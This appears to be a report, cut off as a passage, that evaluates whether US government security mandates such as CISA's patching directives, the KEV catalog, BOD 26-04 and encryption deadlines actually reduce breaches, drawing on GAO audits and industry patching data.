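# Do government mandates to adopt security technology on deadlines work?

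## What a security mandate is and how to tell whether it worked

A security mandate is a binding order to adopt a security technology or practice, usually by a stated date. Governments issue most mandates, but industry bodies issue some, such as the payment card companies' security standard for businesses that handle card data. Many mandates require routine steps, such as installing an update within two weeks, encrypting a website, or no longer letting staff log in with a password alone. In October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies until the 29th to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws (DiMolfetta, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, 2026).

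A security mandate can be said to work if organisations acquire the technology, if they use it properly, or if they suffer fewer break-ins as a result. Officials often report only that organisations acquired it, leaving the public to assume that proper use and fewer break-ins followed.

### Who can order whom

The most direct mandates are orders from one part of a government to another. In the United States, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives (BODs), which federal civilian agencies must obey. CISA, an agency within that department, writes the directives and tracks compliance. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive on software flaws that attackers were known to have used, states that directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence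 agencies, and that CISA grants no waivers.

A directive can be binding without imposing fines. The 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but carried no penalty for a missed deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The White House budget office provides some leverage because it keeps an enforcement role through its budget powers, according to *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

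These directives do not bind private companies. When CISA (2026) replaced the 2021 directive in June, it could only offer the new one to other organisations as a model. Companies more often face mandates from their industry's regulator. In May 2021, a ransomware attack took Colonial Pipeline's 5,500-mile fuel network offline for nearly a week. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also oversees pipeline security, then issued the first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipeline operators.

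Contracts extend an order to firms it would not otherwise cover. The June 2026 directive applies to firms that run computer systems for agencies only if their contracts require it, but agencies must review those contracts and work out what to change, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The card standard also works through contracts.

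Other mandates are broad legal duties backed by penalties. Many statutes require "reasonable" security without naming a technology or a date, so a company may learn what "reasonable" meant only after a breach. Healey (2023), in *Which Cyber Regulations Fit Which Sectors?*, imagines a firm that thinks it handled an incident very promptly, in eight hours, but pays a fine because its regulator expected better.

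### What the orders require

Patching means installing a vendor's correction for a flaw in its software. It protects only the machines that receive the patch, so an organisation has to know which machines it owns. The 2021 directive required agencies to take a machine off the network if they could not patch it in time.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network. On the web this usually means HTTPS, which also verifies the website's identity. Encryption at rest protects stored data, so a thief who steals a laptop can't read its files. It does much less against an intruder who has logged in as an employee, because the system decrypts any file that employee is allowed to open.

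Multi-factor authentication (MFA) means logging in with two or more kinds of proof, such as a password and a security key. A stolen password is then not enough to open the account, unless the organisation still runs an old login page that accepts a password alone.

Intrusion detection systems watch network traffic, or activity on individual machines, for signs of an attack and raise an alarm. The alarm does not stop the attack unless a person or an automated system acts on it.

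### Naming the method or naming the result

A prescriptive rule requires a particular technology or setting, while a performance-based rule requires a result and leaves the method open. *Cybersecurity Regulation* (Dempsey, 2022) gives the standard for child-resistant medicine caps as an example of a performance-based rule. The cap must withstand 85 per cent of a group of 200 young children for at least five minutes, but the manufacturer may choose the design.

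Cybersecurity has very few rules like that. Dempsey observes that nobody seems ready to write a binding rule requiring a company to keep out 85 per cent of attackers. The closest example may be a 2003 requirement, which Healey cites, that certain critical financial firms resume operations within two hours of a disruption.

The rules that officials call performance-based usually require organizations to manage risk by writing a plan, assessing threats or training staff, rather than to achieve a measurable result. In July 2021 the TSA told pipeline operators to reset every password on their office systems by 25 August and to install patches within 30 days of release, or 15 for the most dangerous flaws. Operators said this was impossible on the equipment they had. A year later the TSA let them write their own patching strategies and timetables, and both the government and the industry praised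 the new version as performance-based. Dempsey disagrees, because the revised rule contains no measure of performance. An auditor can confirm that a plan exists, but that is little evidence that the plan is good or that anyone follows it. Healey argues that the abandoned deadlines were more performance-based than the revised rule, since anyone could check whether an operator had met them.

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed a better way to classify rules. Its *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts them by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they target one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. Under this scheme, a patching deadline can count as requiring an end, but a small and intermediate one, because the public wants fewer break-ins and an installed patch is only a step towards that.

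### From order to outcome

A security mandate is meant to work in four steps: a regulator issues an order, organisations adopt the technology, they use it effectively, and breaches or losses fall. Effective use means that the technology is switched on and set up correctly, that it covers the systems that matter, and that people act on its output. Each step needs its own data, and the data get worse with each step.

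Adoption is the easiest to count. NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024), from the federal standards agency, calls such counts implementation measures and gives the share of systems with up-to-date patches as an example. Some of these numbers come from external scans, such as those CISA runs on agencies' internet-facing systems and reports to each agency weekly, but these scans cannot find flaws visible only from inside the network. For much of the rest, regulators rely on self-attestation, in which the organisation reports its own compliance and nobody checks. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had verified agencies' reports for some directives but not others.

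Effective use is harder to measure. An organisation can send its staff fake phishing emails, count the accounts that still require only a password, or time the response to an alarm. NIST suggests tracking, over five years, the share of incidents caused by badly configured access controls. Few mandates require such measurements.

Outcome data are poor. *Counting the Costs* (Scott, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, compares estimates of cybercrime losses in 2022: about $5 billion from the International Monetary Fund, $10.3 billion from the FBI for the United States alone, and $7.08 trillion from the data company Statista. These estimates measure different things. Of nearly 200 incident reports from companies listed on US stock markets, only seven gave a cost. When GAO criticised the 2023 national cybersecurity strategy for lacking outcome measures, the White House office in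 charge replied that the field had no such measures.

So governments measure adoption instead, which can be a bad guide to whether security improved. Scott recalls older NIST advice to use a mix of characters in passwords and change them often. Users responded by recycling similar passwords and adding endings like "123!", and attackers built dictionaries based on those habits. An organisation could have followed the advice fully and become easier to break into.

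### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how the links combine:

incidents = N × r × (1 − a × u × e)

N is the number of organisations, r is the yearly incident rate without the control, a is the share of organisations that adopt the control, u is the share of adopters that use it effectively, and e is the fraction of incidents that effective use prevents. All the numbers below are invented.

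If 1,000 organisations average 0.1 incidents each per year without protection, they have 100 incidents a year in total. With u at 0.8 and e at 0.5, a control adopted by 50 per cent of them prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 of those incidents, leaving 80. If a mandate lifts adoption to 90 per cent, the prevented share rises to 0.36 and 64 incidents remain, 20 per cent fewer than before the mandate.

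If only 30 per cent of adopters use the control effectively, the same rise in adoption reduces incidents from 92.5 to 86.5. Recorded compliance is the same as before, but most of the benefit is lost. A regulator would then prevent more incidents by leaving adoption at 50 per cent and raising u to 0.8, which would bring incidents down to 80.

A mandate can also lower u. Organisations that adopted a control voluntarily presumably wanted it to work, while some that adopt it to meet a deadline only want to pass the audit. In the last row of the table, u is 0.8 for voluntary adopters and 0.3 for mandated ones.

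| Effective use | Incidents at 50% adoption | Incidents at 90% adoption | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of all adopters | 80 | 64 | 20% |
| 30% of all adopters | 92.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% |
| 80% of volunteers, 30% of conscripts | 80 | 74 | 7.5% |

In the model, each new adopter brings the same kind of benefit as the last, which may be wrong. Scott suggests that MFA might benefit the economy as a whole only once adoption passes some unknown threshold, because until then attackers can pick the accounts that lack it.

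### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Comparing incidents before and after the order can overstate its effect, partly because adoption was often rising anyway. If adoption would have reached 70 per cent without a mandate, incidents would have dropped from 80 to 72 regardless, and the order accounts for only 8 of the 16 incidents avoided in the table's top row.

Self-reporting may also put the official adoption figure well above the true one, because an organisation that must declare its own compliance has an incentive to interpret the requirement loosely.

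Comparing organisations that complied with those that did not is also unreliable. Well-run organisations tend to comply first, and they also keep better inventories and hire better staff, so they would have had fewer breaches even without the control. In the model's terms, their r was lower from the start, and anyone who simply compares the two groups will attribute that difference to the technology.

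Incidents may fall in one industry because its defences are holding, or because criminals have moved to another industry and the national total has not changed. Even the national total can be hard to interpret. Scott describes how the US government stepped up its operations against ransomware gangs while Microsoft's figures appeared to show attacks nearly tripling. The operations may have failed, or attacks might have quadrupled without them.

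Better detection can make a successful mandate look like a failure. Thieves usually copy data and leave the original in place, so the victim may not notice. The spies who tampered with SolarWinds' network software in 2020 went undiscovered for about nine months. If a mandate cuts incidents from 80 to 64, but new monitoring raises the share that organisations notice from 40 to 60 per cent, recorded incidents rise from 32 to about 38. A new reporting law can have the same effect.

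### What a good comparison looks like

A convincing study has to estimate what would have happened without the mandate by comparing covered organisations with others that are not covered, or not yet covered. The two groups should be similar in size, line of business and appeal to attackers, and their incident counts should have moved in parallel for some years before the mandate. They also need the same reporting rules and similar means of detecting incidents. Good comparison groups can be found where a rule applies to some organisations earlier than others, where neighbouring states legislate in different years, or where a size threshold exempts firms just below it.

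The study then compares the change in incidents between the two groups. If incidents fall from 80 to 64 in the covered group and from 80 to 72 in the uncovered group, the mandate's estimated effect is 8 fewer incidents. Attackers who switch to the uncovered group will inflate this estimate, and uncovered firms that follow the rule voluntarily will shrink it.

A federal directive usually takes effect at every civilian agency on the same day, which leaves no comparison group. Rules against rare disasters are harder still to evaluate. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) explains that industries such as pipelines have too few catastrophes to show whether a rule has made them less likely. In such cases, it can help to count only the kind of incident the mandate is meant to prevent. An MFA mandate that works, for example, should reduce break-ins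 with stolen passwords. But if break-ins through unpatched software rise over the same months, attackers may just have switched methods.

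## Patching and email-security deadlines for US federal agencies

Since 2015, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used binding operational directives to make federal civilian agencies patch software, secure their email and remove suspect products by fixed dates. The results are better documented than those of most security mandates because CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency, can scan agencies' internet-facing systems itself. But the records mostly cover how many flaws agencies fixed and how fast, and contain little about how many break-ins they avoided.

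### How DHS makes, tracks and closes a directive

DHS drafted its procedure for issuing directives in 2017 but had still not finalized it in January 2020, when GAO was finishing its review of the directives. The procedure has five steps. Staff choose a topic, using scan results and discussions with other agencies, and decide whether a directive is the best way to address it. They write a draft, send it for comment to NIST, the White House budget office and others, and submit it to CISA's director for approval. Within 24 hours of the signature, they notify every agency by email and telephone. A CISA team then tracks compliance and sends agencies scorecards. DHS closes the directive when it has confirmed that every agency has met every requirement, or when a new law or directive makes it unnecessary.

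DHS did not always follow these steps. It is supposed to consult NIST early so that directives do not conflict with federal standards. NIST officials told GAO they often heard about a directive only one or two weeks before it came out, and that DHS did not always use their technical comments. The General Services Administration, which manages government-wide technology contracts, said CISA had not consulted it about vendors before issuing the 2017 directive on email and web security. Vendors were later one of the main obstacles to complying with that directive.

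CISA used scans to check compliance with only two of the five directives GAO reviewed, one on patching and one on email and web settings. For the other three, it relied on agencies to report their own compliance. CISA officials said that scans could not reach many of the affected devices and that they lacked the staff to inspect them by hand. GAO accepted that CISA could not check everything, but pointed out that CISA had no plan to check even a selection of the reports.

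GAO's sample suggests that such checks would have been useful. GAO randomly picked 12 agencies from those that spent more than $30 million a year on cybersecurity and asked them for evidence. Two could not show that they had completed a 2016 directive on network devices, although DHS had reported that every agency had done so.

### Five directives and their results

GAO chose the five directives that still had active requirements at the end of 2018. Its findings were as follows.

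| Directive | What agencies had to do | Time allowed | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOD 15-01 (2015) | Fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems | 30 days | About 2,500 of 3,600 flaws fixed on time over four years | Scans |
| BOD 16-02 (2016) | Secure vulnerable network devices | 45 days | About half done in six months, the rest by October 2018 | Agency reports |
| BOD 17-01 (2017) | Find and remove Kaspersky products | 90 days to begin removal | Done by April 2018 | Agency reports |
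| BOD 18-01 (2017) | Secure email and websites | 90 days to one year | 83–99% done on each requirement, but 7% of agencies met them all | Scans |
| BOD 18-02 (2018) | Have the most important systems assessed and fix the weaknesses | 30 days per weakness | 36 of 196 major weaknesses fixed on time | Agency reports |

BOD 15-01 was the first federal rule to set a deadline for patching critical flaws. CISA scanned for the flaws and notified each agency of those it found, and the agency had 30 days from that notice to patch them. Results improved sharply in the second year but fell back in the fourth.

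| Year, starting 21 May | Fixed within 30 days | Median days to fix | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few flaws stayed open for a very long time. DHS told Congress that agencies had sped up partly because the directive gave them clear expectations and timelines. That is plausible, but the table starts after the directive took effect, so it doesn't show how fast agencies patched before. The scans may also have helped by themselves, since an administrator who gets a weekly list of vulnerable machines has less work to do to find them.

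DHS officials blamed the last year's fall in the on-time rate, from 85 per cent to 61, on a 35-day partial government shutdown in the winter of 2018–19, which sent home many of the people who fix flaws. The shutdown probably explains only part of the fall. If flaws had appeared evenly through the year, and agencies had missed the deadline for every flaw found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it, the rate would have fallen to about 70 per cent. A backlog after staff returned might account for the rest, or an unusual number of flaws might have appeared in those weeks.

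The on-time rate had fallen by April 2019, when DHS replaced the directive with a stricter one, BOD 19-02. It required agencies to fix critical flaws within 15 days and high-severity flaws, the next level down, within 30 days.

BOD 16-02 was a response to hacking tools aimed at firewalls and other network equipment, some of it made by Cisco. Agencies had to secure the affected devices within 45 days or send DHS a plan and monthly updates. Five of the 12 agencies GAO sampled finished on time, and another five finished between April 2017 and October 2018. Across the government, agencies eventually reported securing more than 11,000 devices, about two years late. CISA officials said many devices were so old that agencies had to replace them, and that others supported essential work.

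Agencies found BOD 17-01 much easier to meet. DHS was worried about links between Kaspersky, a Russian security company, and Russian intelligence. It gave agencies 30 days to look for Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start removing them. Ten of the 12 sampled agencies reported having none. The other two removed theirs, the second by early December 2017. The directive did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, so an agency could comply fully and still run some of it.

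BOD 18-01 set requirements for agencies' email and websites. The web requirements included enforcing HTTPS, which the White House had already required in 2015. For email, agencies had to turn off outdated encryption methods and adopt DMARC, a system that lets the owner of a domain (an internet address such as dhs.gov) specify how other mail servers should handle messages that fail an authenticity check. Within a year, agencies had to use the strictest DMARC setting, "reject", so that receiving servers would refuse email forged to look as if it came from the agency.

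By May 2019, agencies had completed between 83 and 99 per cent of the work on each requirement, but only six of the 83 agencies in GAO's analysis met every requirement on every domain. The number had also been six seven months earlier, but three of those agencies had since dropped out of full compliance and three others had reached it. An agency can drop out by opening a new website with the wrong settings.

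Both figures are accurate. The second is so low partly because an agency fails if even one of its domains is faulty. Suppose an agency has a 99.5 per cent chance of setting up any one domain correctly. With two domains, it will get both right about 99 per cent of the time. With 262 email domains, as one agency in GAO's sample had, it will get them all right about 27 per cent of the time. The percentages for each requirement are more useful than the count of perfect agencies for judging how much safer federal email had become.

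Some failures were outside agencies' control. More than 50 agencies used email vendors that would not let them switch off 3DES, an old encryption method. DHS granted a temporary exception in September 2018, seven months after the deadline. Many agencies also struggled with DMARC because it was complicated, and CISA offered them training.

DHS had to do much of the work under BOD 18-02 itself. The directive covers "high value assets", the systems that matter most to an agency or the country. Agencies had reported 212 in the top tier by October 2019. DHS was supposed to assess each one in two ways every three years, or about 142 assessments a year. It completed 61 in fiscal year 2018 and 73 in 2019. It had not yet written the guidance for assessing the other 639 systems, so agencies and outside assessors could not start.

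The completed assessments found 196 major or critical weaknesses, and agencies failed to fix 160 of them within the 30-day limit. Seventy-five were still open in early October 2019. DHS's target was for agencies to fix only 45 per cent of such weaknesses on time.

### Why agencies met some deadlines and missed others

Agencies were fastest at small jobs that their own staff could do. Fixing a critical flaw on a web server usually means installing a vendor's update, and the scan report had already identified the server. Removing antivirus software is also fairly simple, and most of the sampled agencies had no Kaspersky software to remove.

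Agencies were slower when the work required new equipment, a redesign or the cooperation of an outside company. One sampled agency expected to need more than a year to fix a weakness in an important system because it had to redesign its network. Its deadline was 30 days, the same as for an agency that only had to install a patch. DHS acknowledged that weaknesses of this kind often require long-term planning, purchasing and testing.

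The kind of work required seems to have mattered more than the length of the deadline. In the two best years of BOD 15-01, agencies typically fixed a critical flaw in six days when they had 30. They had 45 days to deal with the network devices, and some took two years. A shorter deadline would not have helped agencies replace firewalls any sooner unless they also had the money to buy new ones. DHS seems to have recognised this, because in 2019 it suggested that the White House budget office give agencies extra money to carry out directives.

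It is harder to tell whether external scans improved compliance. Both directives that CISA checked by scanning covered internet-facing systems, where faults are easy to see from outside and often easy to fix. The self-reported directives included much harder work, so their slower progress is not good evidence that agencies make less effort when nobody is checking.

GAO concluded that the directives had often strengthened federal cybersecurity. Its evidence was that agencies had fixed flaws, secured devices and changed settings. It noted that agencies reported 31,107 security incidents in fiscal year 2018, but it did not estimate how many there would have been without the directives.

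### The catalog of exploited flaws

The early patching directives ranked flaws by severity, using a standard score called CVSS. The score reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do, but not whether attackers are using it. CISA calculated that attackers had publicly exploited fewer than 4 per cent of all known flaws. Many flaws rated critical had never been used in a real attack, and some serious attacks had combined several lower-rated flaws.

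BOD 22-01, issued in November 2021, therefore created the KEV catalog. CISA adds a flaw if it has an official identification number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear way to fix it. By default, agencies had two weeks to fix flaws numbered in 2021 or later and six months for older ones. CISA could set other dates, and from early 2022 it mostly gave agencies three weeks.

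These deadlines could never have stopped every attack, because CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it. By CISA's figures, attackers used 42 per cent of the exploited flaws on the day they became public and half within two days. A deadline can still protect agencies from the many attackers who try to exploit a flaw later.

Agencies were supposed to report progress automatically through a federal dashboard, but this took time to set up. A US government performance plan, *FY22-23 Priority Goals*, set a target for only half of agencies to meet that requirement by September 2023.

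That month the catalog passed 1,000 entries, and CISA reported that agencies had fixed more than 12 million "findings" since 2021. That total is less impressive than it sounds, because one flaw on 10,000 laptops counts as 10,000 findings. The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more is a more useful measure. It had fallen by 72 per cent at federal agencies and by 31 per cent among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service.

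This is one of the few comparisons between organisations that had to obey a directive and others that did not. Both groups could see the catalog and received CISA's scans, but only the federal agencies had binding deadlines. The larger federal improvement suggests that the deadlines had an effect beyond that of the information. However, the non-federal group had volunteered for scanning, and it included small local governments that may have had few technical staff. The groups may also have started with different backlogs, and a large percentage fall is easier to achieve when many of the unpatched flaws are old ones with patches that have been available for years.

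According to The Record, CISA also claimed that federal exposure to attack through listed flaws on internet-facing systems fell 79 per cent between fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Part of that drop was probably a one-time clean-up, because the first batches of catalog entries contained many old flaws.

### Were federal agencies faster than everyone else?

The most detailed outside study comes from Bitsight, a company that scans the internet and sells assessments of organisations' security. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) examined about 1.4 million organisations during 2023. Bitsight could detect 195 of the listed flaws, about a fifth of the catalog, and only on systems visible from the internet.

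A study like this has to deal with flaws that are still open when the observations end. If researchers leave them out, organisations look faster than they are. If researchers count only the fixes they have seen and treat every other flaw as permanently open, organisations look slower. Edwards used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to estimate how long patients take to recover or die. The basic formula is:

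share still open = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × ...

n is the number of flaws open and under observation at the start of each period, and d is the number that organisations fix during it. Suppose a scanner finds 100 flaws and organisations fix 20 in the first month, leaving 80 per cent open. The scanner found 30 of the remaining flaws only a month before the study ended, so the study can't follow them into a second month. Organisations fix 10 of the other 50 in the second month, again leaving 80 per cent open. The estimated share still open after two months is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Simply counting 30 fixes out of 100 would give 70 per cent.

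With this method, Edwards estimated that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix any other flaw. The catalog did not cause the whole difference, because about 60 per cent of the listed flaws in the study had a critical severity score, compared with 30 per cent of the others, and organisations tend to fix critical flaws first anyway. Among flaws of the same severity, organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast. There was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

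Even without a deadline, organisations would probably fix listed flaws faster than unlisted ones of equal severity. CISA lists only flaws that have a known remedy and that attackers are already using, and active attacks tend to bring news coverage and vendor warnings. Organisations fixed flaws linked to ransomware about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws, and presumably would have hurried to fix many of the ransomware-linked ones without a federal list.

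Comparing federal agencies with other organisations is a better way to judge the mandate's effect, since everyone can read the catalog but only agencies must obey its deadlines. Edwards found that agencies were on average 63 per cent more likely than other organisations to fix a listed flaw by CISA's deadline. The absolute gap, averaged over all the deadlines, was about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6 per cent on time and other organisations fixed 34.2 per cent, a relative difference of about 56 per cent.

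Agencies did better than other organisations, but they still missed the deadline for almost half of the critical flaws they were supposed to fix within a week. BOD 22-01 also can't explain the whole gap. Federal agencies are often large, and Edwards found that larger organisations generally fixed listed flaws faster. Agencies had also been working under patching deadlines since 2015. To isolate the directive's effect, researchers would need to know how far ahead agencies already were before November 2021.

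### A growing list and slower patching

Most organisations in more recent data could use the catalog but were not bound by the order. Verizon's annual breach study found that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 to 43 days. Over the same period, exploited flaws became the most common way into an organisation, rising from 20 to 31 per cent of known entry points in Verizon's breach data.

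The patching analysis used more than a billion records from the security company Qualys, collected over four years of Verizon reports. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, published by Qualys, describes defenders as working harder and still falling behind. The other numbers support that description. The median organisation had 11 listed flaws to patch in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Multiplying these medians by the overall shares of listed flaws fixed, 38 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2025, gives about 4.2 fixes in each year. Combining a median with an overall percentage gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that organisations fixed about as many listed flaws as before while the number they had to fix grew.

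Verizon's 43 days and Bitsight's 174 are not directly comparable, so the difference does not show that patching became four times faster. Bitsight looked at internet-facing systems from outside, whether or not the owner was a customer. Verizon's median also appears to cover only flaws that organisations eventually fixed, because if only 26 per cent of all flaws get fixed, there is no median time to fix for the full set.

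If organisations can fix only so many flaws in a month, adding urgent deadlines will mostly change which ones they miss. BOD 22-01 could make this worse, because it usually gave a listed flaw the same deadline wherever it appeared. In a 2023 statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative*, CISA acknowledged that a flaw in a public web server that gives access to customer accounts is much more urgent than the same flaw in an internal system that shows the cafeteria menu.

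### The 2026 directive

In June 2026 CISA replaced BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 with BOD 26-04, one of its first responses to an executive order on AI signed that month. The new directive is meant to make agencies act faster on the most dangerous flaws and let them postpone the rest. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems.

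The deadline for each flaw on each machine depends on four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC, a security centre that published a guide to the decision table, defines them as follows in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*:

- **Listed:** Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- **Exposed:** Can strangers reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **Automatable:** Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
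- **Total control:** Does the flaw give an attacker full control of the vulnerable software, or reveal everything on the system?

CISA publishes the answers to three of these questions for every numbered flaw. The agency has to answer the question about exposure, because only it knows where its machines are and how they connect. The resulting deadlines are:

| | Listed, exposed | Listed, not exposed | Not listed, exposed | Not listed, not exposed |
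|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable, total control | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days | 60 days |
| Automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not automatable, total control | 3 days and a check for intruders | 14 days | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

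Across the 16 combinations of answers, three or four "yes" answers always mean a deadline of three days, and two usually mean 14 days. Agencies have at most 14 days to fix a listed flaw and at least 60 days to fix one that is neither listed nor exposed.

Some flaws now get a three-day deadline before anyone has seen an attack. Under BOD 22-01, CISA needed evidence of exploitation before it could list a flaw. Now an unlisted flaw is urgent if attackers can reach it from the internet, automate the attack and take full control.

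The directive also adds a check for intruders, called forensic triage, because a patch closes the way in but does not remove an attacker who has already used it. Agencies must do this check when a listed flaw gives an attacker total control and is also exposed or automatable.

Agencies also have to label their internet-facing machines, keep them open to CISA's scanners and confirm their lists of public addresses every quarter, according to CISA. Without these requirements, an agency that forgot a server was reachable from the internet might give itself 14 days, or even 60, to patch it instead of three. Automox, a company that sells patching software, says an agency must treat a machine as exposed if any detection method shows that outsiders can reach it.

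### One flaw in the table

On Tuesday 24 November 2026, CISA added Fail2Install, a flaw in the website software Drupal, to the KEV catalog and gave agencies a deadline of Friday 27 November. The Hacker News' *Drupal Fail2Install Exploit Details Emerge as Critical RCE Flaw Faces Active Exploitation* (2026) reports that, under certain conditions, an attacker without a password could use Drupal's installation page to take over an existing site or run code on it.

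When a listed flaw lets attackers take over an agency's public website and run code on it, the answers on listing, exposure, and total control are all "yes." The agency then has three days to patch and must check for intruders, whether or not attackers can automate the exploit.

If the same version of Drupal runs an internal staff site that nobody can reach from the internet, the agency has three days, plus the check, if attackers can automate the exploit and 14 days if they can't. Before CISA listed the flaw, the agency would have had 60 days to patch the internal site if the exploit could be automated, and otherwise could have waited for the next major upgrade. For the public site, it would have had three days if the exploit could be automated and 14 if not.

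A three-day deadline can also leave little working time. In this example, Thursday 26 November was Thanksgiving, and the deadline fell the next day.

### Is three days too short?

Before publishing the directive, CISA tested the new categories on data from one large civilian agency. Only about 1 per cent of the flaws on its machines fell into the three-day class, while more than 60 per cent could wait until the next system upgrade, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. This is CISA's best answer to the complaint that agencies cannot patch everything in three days, since the directive sets that deadline for only some flaws.

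This is only one agency, however, and 1 per cent of a million unpatched instances would still be 10,000 in the urgent class. The urgent share could also be much higher at an agency that runs hundreds of public websites than at one whose computers mostly sit behind a firewall.

In *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), the security advisory firm IANS calls the deadlines unusually aggressive and shorter than those at most mature companies. It notes that weekends and holidays count toward them. It also finds the requirement for forensic triage vague, and guesses that agencies will mostly have to search their logs for known signs of an attack. An agency that does only a quick search could meet the deadline but miss an intruder.

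Past results give the critics some support. Even in the best years of BOD 15-01, agencies took a median of six days to fix a critical flaw on an internet-facing system, so at least half of those fixes would have missed a three-day deadline. In the Bitsight data, when CISA asked agencies to fix critical flaws within a week, they fixed only a little over half in time.

Qualys, which sells patching tools, is more optimistic. Its *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA & Comply with CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) says that most high-risk flaws are on ordinary staff computers and similar machines that are not critical to operations, and that agencies can patch those automatically. Qualys has a commercial interest in this claim, but the argument is reasonable for those machines. Automatic patching helps less with the systems that delayed agencies under the earlier directives, such as old equipment and servers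 that could not easily go offline.

*CISA BOD 26-04*, from Action1, another patching company, argues instead that 72 hours may be too long. CISA's figures partly support this, since attackers used half of the exploited flaws within two days of disclosure. But agencies would gain little from a one-day limit that they routinely missed. For the most urgent flaws, it may be more realistic to block access to affected machines at once and patch them over the following days.

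Blocking access may also be the only option when a fix is late. According to the commentary site Patch Day Alert, CISA's deadline for one flaw in Palo Alto Networks equipment in 2026 fell four days before the company had a patch. CISA will list a flaw that has no patch if there is another suitable way to reduce the risk. An agency can then meet the deadline only by using a workaround or disconnecting the equipment.

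Another objection is that the directive considers each flaw separately. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that CISA was right to stop relying mainly on severity scores but had overlooked what attackers can do after they get in. A flaw on a minor machine can be disastrous if the machine holds an administrator's login details. Even when an agency cannot patch the flaw, it can reduce that danger by removing unnecessary privileges. The table's question about total control misses this risk because it covers only the vulnerable software or system.

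Agencies do not have to follow the new timelines until 7 December 2026, so there are no compliance figures yet. The same date applies to cloud companies that want to keep selling to the government, under rules from FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its new rules on finding and fixing flaws compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP brought the start forward by almost six months and cut the grace period to three months. It said the monthly scans most certified services relied on were no longer sufficient, which is hard to dispute when some flaws have a three-day deadline.

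FedRAMP's rules are stricter than CISA's in some ways and more flexible in others. A cloud company must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they can't. But it may take longer to fully repair a flaw if it first changes its systems so that attackers can no longer reach the flaw from the internet or automate an attack on it.

Cloud companies also face much clearer consequences for failure than agencies did under BOD 22-01, which carried no penalty for a missed deadline. A company that is not ready by 7 December can keep its certification temporarily under a corrective plan, but FedRAMP will notify every agency about it. After 7 March 2027, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that still breaks the rules.

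## Government requirements for encryption and multi-factor authentication

An agency can never finish patching, because people keep finding new flaws, but encrypting a website or giving staff login cards looks more like a job it can complete. The US government has ordered several such jobs since 2004. Agencies missed the deadlines, often by years, but eventually did most of the work. Their speed depended a good deal on what officials did after issuing the order.

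### Signing the government's domain names

When someone types nist.gov into a browser, a server called a resolver, often run by an internet provider, looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The original system gave resolvers no way to detect a forged address, so an attacker could plant one and send visitors to a copy of the site.

DNSSEC, a set of extensions to DNS, lets the owner of a domain sign its records with a cryptographic key. The operators of the level above publish a fingerprint of that key so that others can verify it. For example, the operators of .gov publish a fingerprint of nist.gov's key, and the operators of the DNS root do the same for .gov. A resolver that checks this chain can reject a forged answer.

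In August 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky presented a practical way to plant false DNS answers. Later that month, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered agencies to adopt DNSSEC. Evans (2008), in *Securing the Federal Government's Domain Name System Infrastructure*, told them to sign all their .gov domains by December 2009 and gave them two weeks to submit draft plans. OMB would track their progress through their annual security reports.

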